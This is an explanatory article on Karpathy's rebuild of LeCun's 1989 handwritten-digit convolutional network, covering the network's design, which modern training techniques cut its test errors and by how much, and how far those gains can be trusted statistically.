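# Karpathy's Reproduction of LeCun's 1989 Convolutional Network and the Gains from Modern Techniques

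## What was the 1989 network, and how closely did Karpathy rebuild it?

In 1989 seven researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories published a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes how they trained it on zip codes from real US mail, with training determining every adjustable number in the network. The team's next paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues), contrasts this approach with an earlier digit reader whose first few layers people had set by hand. Andrej Karpathy, a deep learning researcher who has led computer vision at Tesla, says the 1989 network is, to his knowledge, the earliest real-world use of a neural network trained end to end with backpropagation, which is still the standard method.

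Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in March 2022 and described the work in a blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. The post also ran on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, and Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turned it into a set of teaching notebooks. Karpathy first tried to reproduce the original result with current software. He then changed how the network trains and cut its errors on new digits from 82 to 32 out of 2,007, or about 60%, without enlarging the network or adding labelled digits. The 82 errors were made by his initial rebuild, so what the 60% means depends partly on how closely that rebuild matched the original.

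### How such a network learns

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is made of small units arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds up the products, adds one more parameter called a bias, and passes the total through a curved function. The 1989 network used the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends. Its last layer had ten units, one per digit, and its answer was the digit whose unit had the highest value.

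Training requires a loss function, which measures how wrong the network is. The Bell Labs team used mean squared error. For an image of a 3, the desired value is +1 for the unit that stands for 3 and −1 for the other nine units. The loss is the squared difference between desired and actual values, averaged over units and images (up to a constant factor).

Backpropagation then works out which way to move each parameter. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the output layer back towards the input, and in one sweep it gives the rate at which the loss *L* would change if any given parameter *w* rose slightly. Those rates together form the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step downhill:

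$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A strict version of the method averages the gradient over all the training images before each step. Stochastic gradient descent takes a step after each image or small batch, so the steps are noisier but far more frequent. One run through the whole training set is called a pass, or epoch.

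A network with enough parameters can overfit, meaning that it fits the training images, including their quirks, but does badly on new ones. Researchers therefore keep some labelled images out of training and report the share of images the network labels wrongly in each set. This share is called the training error for the images used in training and the test error for those held out.

### The layers and their 9,760 parameters

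Four of the seven authors also patented the network. Denker, Howard and colleagues (1991) describe it unit by unit in *Hierarchical Constrained Automatic Learning Network for Character Recognition*, and their figures match the published total exactly.

The input is a grey image of 16 × 16 pixels. The first layer, H1, is convolutional. It slides a kernel, a 5 × 5 grid of weights, across the image in steps of two pixels, starting at one corner. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds the products and a bias, and applies the tanh. Eight positions across and eight down give an 8 × 8 map of where the kernel's pattern occurs in the image. Where the kernel extends past the edge, the missing pixels take a constant background value of −1.

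All 64 units in such a map use the same 25 weights. This is called weight sharing, and it avoids learning the same detector 64 times. A detector for a slanted stroke, for example, is likely to be useful anywhere in the image. Moving the detector two pixels at a time discards some information about position, which the designers also wanted because a feature's presence matters more than its exact location.

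H1 has 12 maps, each with its own kernel. The second layer, H2, has 12 maps of 4 × 4 and works much like H1, except that each unit takes a 5 × 5 patch from the same position in eight different H1 maps, for a total of 200 inputs. All the units in one H2 map again share their weights. H3 has 30 units, each connected to all 192 units of H2. The ten output units each take input from all 30 units of H3.

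| Layer | Units | Connections, biases included | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 12 × 64 = 768 | 768 × 26 = 19,968 | 12 × 25 + 768 = 1,068 |
| H2 | 12 × 16 = 192 | 192 × 201 = 38,592 | 12 × 200 + 192 = 2,592 |
| H3 | 30 | 30 × 193 = 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output | 10 | 10 × 31 = 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64,660 | 9,760 |

(One stray line in the patent makes the H2 maps 12 × 12. Only 4 × 4 fits the totals.)

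Weight sharing lets the network's 64,660 connections use fewer than 10,000 parameters. The team saw this as the main defence against overfitting. They believed a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have had far too many parameters to do well on new digits. However, H3 shares no weights and holds 59% of the parameters.

The biases are easy to get wrong when rebuilding the network. Units in a map share their weights but not their biases, so H1 has 768 biases. Convolutional layers in current software normally have one bias per map, which would give the network 8,824 parameters. Karpathy's version has 9,760, so he reproduced the separate biases.

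### The original result

The 9,298 postal digits came from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The team used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. A typical digit was originally about 40 × 60 pixels, each black or white. The team shrank each digit to fit the 16 × 16 frame while keeping its proportions, which produced the grey pixels.

Training took three days on a SUN-4/260 workstation. It consisted of 23 passes, or 167,693 presentations of a single image, at about a second and a half each. LeCun and colleagues reported a final training error of 0.14% (10 misses) and a test error of 5.0% (102 misses out of 2,007, which is closer to 5.1%). The gap between the two rates shows that the network overfit despite the shared weights.

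The network's error rate fell to about 1% if it could decline the roughly 12% of digits on which two or more outputs were nearly equal, according to lecture slides in Harvey Mudd College's *Additional Applications of Backpropagation*. This lower rate is relevant because a post office can send doubtful cases to a human sorter.

### The rebuild

The Bell Labs team wrote the network in Lisp, on top of a neural network simulator by Léon Bottou and LeCun. Karpathy wrote his in PyTorch, a Python library that computes gradients automatically. The same 23 passes that took three days in 1989 took about 90 seconds on the processor of a MacBook Air, which is roughly 3,000 times faster.

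He also tried an A100, a data-centre graphics chip far more powerful than the laptop, but training got slower. Such chips are fast because they do many multiplications at once. This network needs only about 64,000 per image, and stochastic gradient descent must finish one image before starting the next, so most of the chip sits idle, while launching each operation still takes a fixed amount of time. Karpathy estimated that using the whole training set for each step would bring a further speedup of about 100 times. But 23 passes would then contain 23 steps instead of 167,693, and the network would surely need many more passes to perform as well.

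A later web demo, *LeCun 1989 CNN*, repeats the exercise without any machine learning library. It implements every operation in handwritten JavaScript, and training takes about 27 seconds. The hardware may well differ, but the shorter time suggests that PyTorch's overhead took up much of the 90 seconds even on Karpathy's laptop.

| | 1989 network | Rebuilt baseline | *LeCun 1989 CNN* |
|---|---|---|---|
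| Digits | postal digits | MNIST | MNIST |
| Training error | 0.14% | 0.62% | 0.86% |
| Test error | 5.0% | 4.09% | 4.19% |
| Test misses out of 2,007 | 102 | 82 | 84 |

Karpathy's baseline, his version before he added any modern techniques, misclassified more training digits than the original (45 against 10) but fewer test digits. He said he had matched the original numbers roughly but not exactly.

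### What Karpathy guessed or replaced

The biggest substitution was the data. Karpathy believed the postal digits no longer existed, so he made a stand-in from MNIST, a later and larger collection of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. He shrank the images to 16 × 16 by bilinear interpolation, in which each new pixel is a weighted average of the old pixels nearest to it. He then drew 7,291 training and 2,007 test images at random, without repeats. These set sizes match those of 1989, but the handwriting and the preparation of the images differ.

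His other guesses came from gaps in the 1989 paper, several of which the patents now fill. One gap concerns the range of the random initial weights, which depends on *F*, the number of inputs to a unit. In the file that Karpathy read, the formula seemed to have lost some symbols, and he took it to be 2.4/√*F*. Denker and colleagues give 2.4/*F*, with no square root. That scan is poor, but *Hierarchical constrained automatic learning neural network for character recognition* (Denker, Howard and colleagues, 1991), a sister patent on a related network, gives the same range in clean text. Karpathy's guess was therefore very probably wrong, which would make his initial weights about 5 times too large in H1 and about 14 times too large in H2.

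The guess had a sound basis. If a unit has *F* inputs and its weights are drawn uniformly from −*a* to *a*, the standard deviation of its total is *a*√(*F*/3) times the typical size of an input. With *a* = 2.4/√*F*, this factor is about 1.4 in every layer, so signals keep their strength through the network, as modern practitioners want. With *a* = 2.4/*F*, it is about 0.1 in H2, so signals start out weak. Training can recover from either start, and how much the difference affected the final error is unknown.

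The 1989 paper also doesn't specify the wiring between H1 and H2, describing it only as "chosen according to a scheme that will not be discussed here". Karpathy chose overlapping blocks. In the actual scheme, which is given in the patent, four of the twelve H1 maps feed every H2 map. The other eight form a ring, and each group of three H2 maps takes four neighbours from it: maps 1 to 4 for the first group, 3 to 6 for the second, 5 to 8 for the third, and 7, 8, 1 and 2 for the last. The designers wanted neighbouring maps to receive similar error signals and so take on similar roles. Any scheme with eight inputs per map gives the same 2,592 parameters, so the matching total doesn't show whether the wiring is right.

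Karpathy also used an ordinary tanh, though he suspected that the original was rescaled. The patent supports this by giving the function as *A* tanh(*Sa*), where *a* is now the unit's total input and the constants *A* and *S* set the height and steepness of the curve. It does not specify the two constants, however, so it does not fully confirm his suspicion. The scaling matters most at the output, where the training targets are +1 and −1. An ordinary tanh approaches these values but never reaches them, so training keeps increasing the weights and pushes the unit into the flat part of the curve, where gradients almost vanish. If *A* is greater than 1, the output can reach the targets.

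Karpathy chose the last replacement, plain stochastic gradient descent, deliberately. The Bell Labs team had also estimated how sharply the loss curves with respect to each parameter and used the estimate to set that parameter's step size (a simplified form of Newton's method). Karpathy left this out because it is complicated and because the 1989 paper did not credit it with a large gain in speed. Denker and colleagues valued it instead for giving reliable results without much adjustment by hand. Leaving it out may partly explain why the rebuilt baseline fits its training digits less closely than the original did, though the starting weights and the tanh may also contribute.

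### Why 82 misses do not beat 102

Test error depends on the test images as well as the network. LeCun's network missed 102 Buffalo digits and Karpathy's missed 82 MNIST digits, but Karpathy's could still be the worse network if the MNIST digits are easier to read. The gap might also be due to chance. If both networks had a true error rate of about 4.6%, their error counts on two separate test sets of 2,007 digits would still differ by 20 or more about one time in eight.

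The 84 misses in *LeCun 1989 CNN* are some evidence that Karpathy's 82 did not come from a bug in his code. But that version also uses MNIST, so it does not bring his result any closer to an exact replication, which would need the postal digits, along with the wiring and starting weights from the patent. Karpathy's network has the right layers and the right number of parameters, was trained in roughly the old way, and has a test error within a percentage point of the original. It is a reasonable starting point for his next step because he measured the modern techniques on MNIST digits too, so the change of data affects the figures both before and after.

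## Which changes cut the errors, and by how much?

Karpathy changed the rebuilt baseline in four steps and kept each change when he added the next.

| Setup | Passes | Training error | Test error | Test misses (as printed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt baseline | 23 | 0.62% | 4.09% | 82 |
| + cross-entropy, no tanh on the outputs | 23 | 0.00% | 4.38% | 87 |
| + AdamW with a little weight decay | 23 | 0.00% | 3.59% | 72 |
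| + shifts of up to one pixel | 60 | 1.70% | 2.19% | 43 |
| + dropout of 0.25 and ReLU | 80 | 1.47% | 1.59% | 32 |

Some of the printed counts are one too low. *精读Karpathy文章"深度神经网络:33年前与33年后"*, a Chinese line-by-line reading of the code, quotes the line responsible, which multiplies the error rate by the number of digits and drops everything after the decimal point. A tiny rounding error can therefore lower the count by one. An error of 4.38% must mean 88 misses out of 2,007, and 2.19% must mean 44.

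Only the error figures from the modified runs are usable, because the printed test loss in each run is an exact copy of the training loss. The two match even where the network made no mistakes on the training digits and 88 on the test digits.

### Cross-entropy instead of squared error

Call the total that reaches output unit *k* *z*<sub>k</sub>, and its target (+1 or −1) *t*<sub>k</sub>. The baseline's loss for one image is

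$$L_{\text{squared}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\left(\tanh z_k - t_k\right)^2$$

Karpathy removed the tanh from the output layer and switched to cross-entropy, the standard loss for sorting inputs into categories. A function called softmax turns the ten totals into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability of the right digit, *c*:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = -\ln p_c$$

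Suppose the image is a 3, and the totals are 1 for the 3, 2 for the 8 and −2 for each of the other eight digits, so the network wrongly answers 8. With squared error, the tanh turns the totals into 0.76, 0.96 and −0.96. The squared differences from the targets are 0.06 for the 3, 3.86 for the 8 and 0.01 for the other eight together. The loss is their average over the ten digits, about 0.39. With cross-entropy, the exponentials of the totals are 2.72 for the 3, 7.39 for the 8 and 0.14 for each of the others. Dividing by their sum, 11.19, gives the 3 a probability of 0.243 and the 8 a probability of 0.660. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the 3's probability, 1.415.

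The two losses are on different scales, so comparing 0.39 with 1.415 isn't very useful. The important difference for training is how the gradient changes as a mistake gets worse. When the total for the 8 is 2, the gradient that pushes it down is 0.028 under squared error and 0.66 under cross-entropy. If the total rises to 5, making the network more confidently wrong, the cross-entropy gradient grows to 0.98, but the squared-error gradient falls to 0.00007 because the tanh is almost flat there. Squared error on tanh outputs therefore gives almost no correction for the most confident mistakes.

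The training results fit this account, since misses fell from 45 to none. But better fitting by itself did not reduce errors on new digits. Test misses rose from 82 to 88, a difference that could easily be chance.

Even the training gain may come more from removing the output tanh than from switching to cross-entropy. Karpathy suspected that tanh outputs with squared error need much more careful starting weights, and his own were probably too large. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) gives a cleaner comparison because it applies squared error directly to the output totals, without a tanh. Squared error did at least as well as cross-entropy in 22 of the paper's 28 tasks. On MNIST, a convolutional network reached 97.7% accuracy with either loss.

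### AdamW and a little weight decay

Plain stochastic gradient descent uses one learning rate for every parameter. Adam, a popular alternative, adapts the step for each parameter. It keeps a running average *m* of the parameter's gradient *g* and another, *v*, of the gradient squared. AdamW adds weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2$$

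$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of the decay. If one parameter's gradients are steadily 100 times larger than another's, *m* and √*v* are both 100 times larger, so the two parameters' steps are the same size. If a gradient keeps changing sign, *m* stays small and so do the steps. The curvature estimates Karpathy left out of the rebuild had a similar purpose.

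Weight decay discourages the large weights that a network often needs to fit the quirks of individual training examples. Many programs used to implement it as a penalty added to the loss. Adam divides the gradient of that penalty by √*v* too, so the parameters with the largest gradients receive the least decay. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) moved the decay outside the division, which gives the formula above. This reduced test error by a relative 15% in the paper's image recognition experiments.

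Karpathy lowered the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0001 during training and left the weight decay λ at its default, which is 0.01 in the documentation for PyTorch's *AdamW*. This is mild compared with the 0.1 that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as typical for large language models. If Karpathy still took one step per image and lowered the rate evenly, a parameter with no gradient would have shrunk by about 28% over the 23 passes.

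Test error fell from 4.38% to 3.59%. Training error was already zero, so AdamW helped by reaching different parameters that also fit every training digit but do better on new ones. Karpathy gave weight decay some of the credit. The falling learning rate may also have helped, since Loshchilov and Hutter found that lowering the rate on a schedule can help Adam substantially. Karpathy changed the optimiser, the schedule and the decay together, so his result can't separate their effects. It isn't clear that even their combined effect was large, because a rerun of the unmodified baseline script, reported in the Chinese reading, got 71 misses.

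### Shifting the images

At this point the network fit its training digits perfectly but still misclassified 72 test digits, which is overfitting. Karpathy responded with data augmentation, shifting the training images by up to one pixel horizontally or vertically. A 3 moved one pixel to the left is still a 3, so each labelled image yields several training examples without new labelling.

Although the network applies the same detectors across the whole image, its design doesn't guarantee the same answer for a shifted digit, so it has to learn this from examples. The kernels in H1 move two pixels at a time, which means a one-pixel shift puts different pixels under the kernel at every position and changes the values throughout the map. H3 then has a separate weight for each position in the H2 maps.

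Karpathy also raised the number of passes from 23 to 60, because the shifts in effect enlarge the training set. The extra passes alone might have caused the improvement, so he tried them in the original setting and found that they did not help substantially.

Training the network on each digit in varying positions cut test error from 3.59% to 2.19%, the largest drop in the series. Training error rose from zero to 1.70%, which is a good sign here because the network could no longer rely on memorised pixel patterns. The gap between training and test error shrank from 3.6 percentage points to 0.5.

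Tolerance to small shifts is probably only part of what the network gains from augmentation. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) compared training on mirrored photographs with using networks built to give the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image. Augmentation could help more than the built-in property, especially with small and medium training sets. They trace some of the advantage to the extra randomness it adds to training.

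One-pixel shifts are also among the mildest forms of augmentation. Cireşan, Meier, Gambardella and Schmidhuber (2010) trained a network without convolution on heavily deformed digits, with new deformations at every pass (see *mnist-deep-mlp*). It got 0.35% of MNIST's test digits wrong, but it had about 12 million weights and trained for about 800 passes. Karpathy's network already mislabelled 1.70% of its training digits after one-pixel shifts, so it may be too small to benefit much from stronger distortions.

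### Dropout and ReLU

Karpathy's last step was to add dropout just before H3, the layer with the most parameters. For each training image, dropout sets each of H3's 192 inputs to zero with a probability of 0.25, which removes about 48 of them. PyTorch multiplies the rest by 4/3 to keep the average total the same. Dropout is off when the network classifies new digits, so H3 uses all 192 inputs.

With dropout, a unit in H3 can't rely on any one feature, because that feature is missing a quarter of the time. Fund adds in the lecture notes *Deep learning* that dropout in effect trains many overlapping networks with shared weights. This should matter more when there is less data, as Michael Nielsen also expected when he used dropout on tiny subsets of MNIST.

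He also replaced the remaining tanh functions with ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Setting a ReLU's output to zero turns it off, whereas setting a tanh's output to zero puts it in the middle of its range of −1 to 1, which doesn't mean that a feature is absent. ReLU also has no flat part for positive inputs, although Fund notes that a unit stuck on the negative side gets no gradient and may never recover.

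Adding dropout and ReLU and training for 80 passes, 20 more than before, cut test error from 2.19% to 1.59%. Karpathy found that ReLU alone brought no substantial gain in the original network, and concluded that dropout accounted for most of the improvement. That is reasonable, but he didn't test ReLU alongside the other changes. Dropout makes the training digits harder to fit, yet training error also fell, from 1.70% to 1.47%, so ReLU or the extra passes may have contributed.

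### How to divide the credit

The four steps removed a net 50 misses. By the printed counts, augmentation removed 29 (58% of the net), AdamW 15, and dropout with ReLU 11, while cross-entropy added 5. The corrected counts, in the same order, are 28, 16, 12 and 6.

These shares depend on the order of the steps. Suppose two techniques would each fix 30 misses on their own, and 20 of those are the same digits. Whichever technique comes first gets credit for 30, and the other gets 10. Augmentation and dropout could well overlap because both reduce overfitting, and dropout would probably have fixed more misses if Karpathy had added it first. Cross-entropy could also have helped more if he had added it later. It corrects confident mistakes faster, which doesn't help a network that already overfits but might help once shifts and dropout make the training set hard to fit.

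The table covers five of the 16 possible combinations of the four steps. Augmentation still probably contributed the most, since adding it cut errors by nearly twice as much as any other step, and extra training passes didn't explain the drop. The exact 58% figure applies only to this sequence of steps.

### What did not help

Karpathy tried a few more ideas without getting substantially better results. He named one of them, weight normalisation, which splits a unit's weights into a length and a direction and trains the two separately. By then the training and test errors were only 0.12 percentage points apart, so there was little overfitting left to remove.

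Karpathy also built a miniature vision transformer with roughly as many parameters as the convolutional network and about the same computation per image, but it did worse. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how much each patch should draw on the others. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, so it usually needs more data. He gave no error rate, so the size of the gap is unknown, and he may have spent less effort tuning the transformer.

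### What the improvement cost

Training for 80 passes instead of 23 would have taken the 1989 workstation about 3.5 times as long, or about ten and a half days instead of three (Karpathy rounded up to almost 12). AdamW also updates two running averages for every parameter after each image, which by a rough count increases the arithmetic per step by about a quarter.

Classifying a digit takes essentially the same amount of compute as before. The loss, the optimiser, the shifts and dropout are used only during training, and ReLU takes slightly less compute than tanh. A post office would train the network once and then run it on every envelope, so the compute needed for classification matters more than the compute needed for training.

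### More data instead, or as well

MNIST has 60,000 training digits, so Karpathy could also test the network with more labelled examples. He trained the unmodified baseline for 100 passes on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many as before, and then combined the larger training set with all the modern changes. Fund reports a classroom rerun of the same comparison that used "a bunch of these changes", though not necessarily all of them.

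| | Karpathy: test error | Cut from baseline | Fund: test error | Cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.09% | – | 4.14% | – |
| More data only | 2.74% | 33% | 3.05% | 26% |
| Modern changes only | 1.59% | 61% | 2.09% | 50% |
| Both | 1.25% | 69% | 1.31% | 68% |

The modern changes cut errors more than the extra data did in both versions, and they took much less compute to train. Training with the extra data meant 100 passes over 50,000 digits, or 5 million presentations, about 30 times as many as in the baseline run. Someone would also have had to label nearly 43,000 more digits.

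The gains from different changes can't simply be added together. In Karpathy's runs, more data removed 27 misses from the baseline but only 7 once the modern changes were in place. Augmentation is a likely reason, since it partly substitutes for more data. Many of the extra digits show familiar shapes in slightly different positions, and one-pixel shifts already provide that variety. Shifts can't provide new handwriting styles, which would explain why more real data still helped a little.

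Fund's figures support this less clearly. In Fund's runs, extra data removed about 22 misses without the modern changes and 16 with them, which again suggests some overlap. But the data removed a larger share of the remaining errors with the changes (37%) than without them (26%), whereas in Karpathy's runs it removed a smaller share with the changes (about 21%) than without them (33%). Neither experiment isolates the effect of augmentation, because both add data to a whole package of changes.

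Geiping and colleagues trained networks on photograph collections of different sizes, with and without augmentation, and calculated how many extra real images would give the same gain as augmentation. At 50,000 real images, a varied mix of distortions gave the same gain as about 100,000 more. This benefit then fell as the collection grew, because some of the distorted images don't resemble real ones. Simple mirroring helped less on small collections but kept helping up to about 350,000 images. One-pixel shifts are closer to mirroring, since a shifted digit looks like a real one. Their networks were far larger than Karpathy's, and they found that wider networks gain more from augmentation, so these figures don't carry over to his digits.

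## How far can the 60% figure be trusted?

Every error rate in Karpathy's series comes from MNIST digits, because he believed that the postal digits used in 1989 no longer existed. They very probably still exist. Stanford University offers 9,298 digits from US mail for download, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing, and thanks LeCun's group at AT&T for them. The images are 16 × 16 pixels with grey values from −1 to 1, as in 1989.

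According to the description that comes with the files, the digits are deslanted, meaning that someone straightened slanted writing, but Le Cun and colleagues mention no straightening when they explain how they prepared their images. The size of the training set also varies between the group's papers. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues count 7,064 training digits in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995). They call this set "cleaned", so the 227 missing digits may be unreadable ones that the team threw out, though they don't say how many they removed. Vapnik gives 9,709 in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), a figure that includes printed digits.

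The group evidently kept several versions of its training set, but the test set stayed at 2,007 digits. The Stanford files are therefore very likely the 1989 digits, perhaps with some later processing. Le Cun and colleagues printed a sample of their test images, so comparing it by eye with the Stanford files might show whether the digits are the same.

### Why the result may not carry over to real mail

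The postal digits are harder to read than MNIST's because the software that cut each zip code into separate digits sometimes lost part of a digit or included stray ink. The upright stroke of a 7, cut off from the rest, looks like a 1 but still has the label 7. In their 1995 comparison, LeCun and colleagues put such damaged images at about 2% of the test set, or roughly 40 digits, and left them in to keep the test objective. LeCun and colleagues also examined the errors of the 1989 network's successor and attributed about half to faulty cutting and another quarter to wrong labels.

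People misread some of these digits too. Simard, Le Cun and Denker report in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (1992) that two members of their group labelled the test set by hand and got 2.5% wrong. The two also disagreed on 2.5% of the digits, so wrong official labels can't explain all the errors. Chaaban and Scheessele, in *Human Performance on the USPS Database*, later showed four students the same digits one at a time on a screen. The students averaged 2.57% errors, or 2.37% once the researchers dropped four digits with wrong labels, and the best student misread 47 digits.

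Karpathy's final error rate of 1.59% would be lower than any of those students' rates if it held on the postal digits. That is possible, since a network trained on damaged digits can learn what the damage typically looks like. Another study, from 2002, put human error at only 1.51%. Chaaban and Scheessele distrust it because its readers saw about 120 digits on a page, which let them compare a doubtful digit with its neighbours, and because someone then had to read their handwritten answers.

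The percentage reduction in errors would probably shrink as well. Removing 61% of the original 102 errors would leave about 40, an error rate of 2.0%, which is still lower than the students' rate. If around 50 of the test digits are effectively unreadable, no technique could remove much more than half of the 102 errors.

Better methods did reduce error on the postal digits. Vapnik reports 5.1% error for a successor of the 1989 network. A special form of weight decay lowered this to 4.1%, and smoothing the input images lowered it to 3.95%. The best result he reports, 3.3%, came from fitting a small new classifier for each test digit, using only the training digits most similar to it. Simard and colleagues then reached 2.6%, and 2.4% with a refinement, by matching each test digit to its nearest training example, using a distance measure that ignores small shifts, rotations and changes in size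 or stroke thickness. The same matching with ordinary pixel distance had 5.9% error. Making a classifier less sensitive to small distortions therefore helps with real mail too, which is encouraging for Karpathy's augmentation step.

Karpathy's one-pixel shifts might help less on the postal digits, however. An MNIST digit sits in a 20 × 20 box with a blank border around it. Karpathy shrank the whole 28 × 28 image to 16 × 16, which left the digit at most about 11 pixels high or wide. The postal digits fill the frame along their longer side, so their position in that direction is already fixed, and a shift can push ink off the edge.

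Results on MNIST can also be a poor guide to which methods work elsewhere. Kermorvant, Bianne and colleagues, in *From isolated handwritten characters to fields recognition* (2009), trained three kinds of classifier on MNIST and on an equally large set of noisy digits from Italian tax forms. A convolutional network's error rose from 0.88% on MNIST to 2.27% on the forms, while a nearest-neighbour method's rose from 0.86% to 11.57%. Those classifiers differed far more than Karpathy's versions of one network, so his ranking is less likely to reverse on other data, but the size of his gain could easily change.

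Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Karpathy's modifications on the postal digits. The experiment would take little compute, since the original training schedule took 90 seconds on his laptop.

### How much could be chance

A test on 2,007 digits only estimates a network's true error rate. The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error, which for an error rate *p* on *n* test digits is

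$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 0.44 percentage points for the baseline's 4.09% error rate and 0.28 for the final 1.59%. The drop of 2.5 points is nearly five times the combined standard error of 0.52, so chance in which digits were tested can't explain it. The 60% figure is much less certain. If the two error counts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction runs from about 42% to 74%.

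The evidence for the individual steps is weaker. Karpathy scored each version on the same test digits, so only the digits that one version gets right and the other gets wrong can show which is better. If a step fixes *b* digits and breaks *c* others, the change is (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) standard errors from zero. Karpathy published each version's total misses but not *b* and *c*, so the table gives two cases. In one, the two versions share no misses. In the other, the worse version also misses half of the digits that the better one misses.

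| Step | Change in misses (corrected) | Standard errors, none in common | Standard errors, half in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no output tanh | +6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| AdamW | −16 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| One-pixel shifts | −28 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Dropout and ReLU | −12 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| All four together | −50 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

By the usual threshold of about two standard errors, only the gain from the shifts is significant in both cases. The gains from AdamW and dropout would also be significant if the versions before and after each change shared about two thirds of the better version's errors. This is plausible because similar networks tend to misclassify the same hard digits.

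These calculations leave out random variation between training runs. Different random starting weights produce different networks, and Karpathy reports only one run per setting. The rerun of his baseline script shows how much this might matter. It got 71 misses, 11 fewer than his own run, and that gap is almost as large as the improvement from adding dropout. Measured from 71, the cut to 32 would be 55%.

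Karpathy also seems to have judged each change by its test error. He doesn't mention a validation set, a third group of labelled digits that researchers use to choose between settings. Choosing on the test set favours settings that happen to suit those particular digits. Suppose he had tried ten settings that would each miss 41 digits on average. If their error counts varied independently, the best setting would miss about 31, and a true 50% cut in errors would look like 62%. The real effect should be smaller, since all the settings are tested on the same digits and he reports only a handful of extra attempts.

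The AT&T researchers also used the test set to make choices. Le Cun and colleagues reported using it to set the thresholds for rejecting doubtful digits. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* (1991) uses two ways to pick a model, the lowest test error and a theoretical bound, which led to nearly the same choice. By 1995, error rates had fallen to around 3%, or 60 misses (about twice Karpathy's final count), and LeCun and colleagues found the statistical uncertainty from such a small test set uncomfortably large.

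Karpathy could have tested on far more digits. MNIST's standard test set has 10,000, which would reduce the standard error at an error rate of 1.59% to 0.13 percentage points. *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructs another 50,000 test digits that MNIST's creators never distributed. Those would also help address the risk that some popular techniques owe part of their reputation to suiting MNIST, since researchers have tried out ideas on it for decades.

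### What the later versions check

*LeCun 1989 CNN*, which has a 4.19% test error, supports only Karpathy's baseline because it includes none of the modern changes. Chameleon's teaching notebooks cover those changes, but they adapt Karpathy's code and could repeat any mistakes in it. Chameleon also publishes no results with the notebooks.

The best check on the gain is Fund's classroom rerun, which cut test error by 50%, against 61% in Karpathy's runs. The difference might be due to luck in either experiment or to any changes Fund left out. The rerun still shows that a large improvement doesn't depend on a single run.

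### How much of the gain needed 33 years?

A researcher in 1989 could have made the most valuable of Karpathy's changes, data augmentation, although he presented them all as what a time traveller from 2022 could do for the network. Karpathy found no mention of augmentation in the 1989 paper and wondered whether the idea was more recent. It was in use at AT&T by 1995, when LeCun and colleagues trained a network on randomly shifted, scaled, rotated and skewed copies of digits. LeCun had even used shifted copies in a small experiment in 1989, turning 120 drawn digits into 480 by placing each one in four horizontal positions. He divided the copies between training and testing, so he was building a data set rather than enlarging an existing one, but the operation was already familiar. Sixty passes through the training data would have taken the 1989 workstation about eight days.

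Some of the other ingredients are also old. In 1991, Vapnik called weight decay well known. Researchers were proposing cross-entropy for neural networks by the late 1980s, and Kunihiko Fukushima used units that work like ReLU in 1969, although such units became standard only after 2010.

Adam and dropout are the truly recent techniques. Adam dates from 2014 and AdamW from 2017, judging by the papers cited in Yu (2022), *The effect of AdamW decoupled weight decay regularization on model structures*. Sebastian Raschka, quoted in Thomas (2026), *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c*, dates dropout to 2012. In Karpathy's sequence, the AdamW step and the step with dropout and ReLU removed 28 misses between them, as many as the shifts alone. The AdamW step also included weight decay and a falling learning rate, so inventions of the 2010s don't account for all 28.

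The AT&T group's later work gives another way to judge the progress made over the 33 years. The group's 1995 comparison includes three convolutional networks descended from the 1989 one, all trained on MNIST's 60,000 training digits.

| Network | Free parameters | Training digits | MNIST test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt baseline, more data | 9,760 | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| LeNet 1 (by 1995) | about 3,000 | 60,000 | 1.7% |
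| Karpathy, modern changes only | 9,760 | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| Karpathy, modern changes and more data | 9,760 | 50,000 | 1.25% |
| LeNet 4 (by 1995) | about 17,000 | 60,000 | 1.1% |
| LeNet 5 (by 1995) | about 60,000 | 60,000 plus distorted copies | 0.9% |

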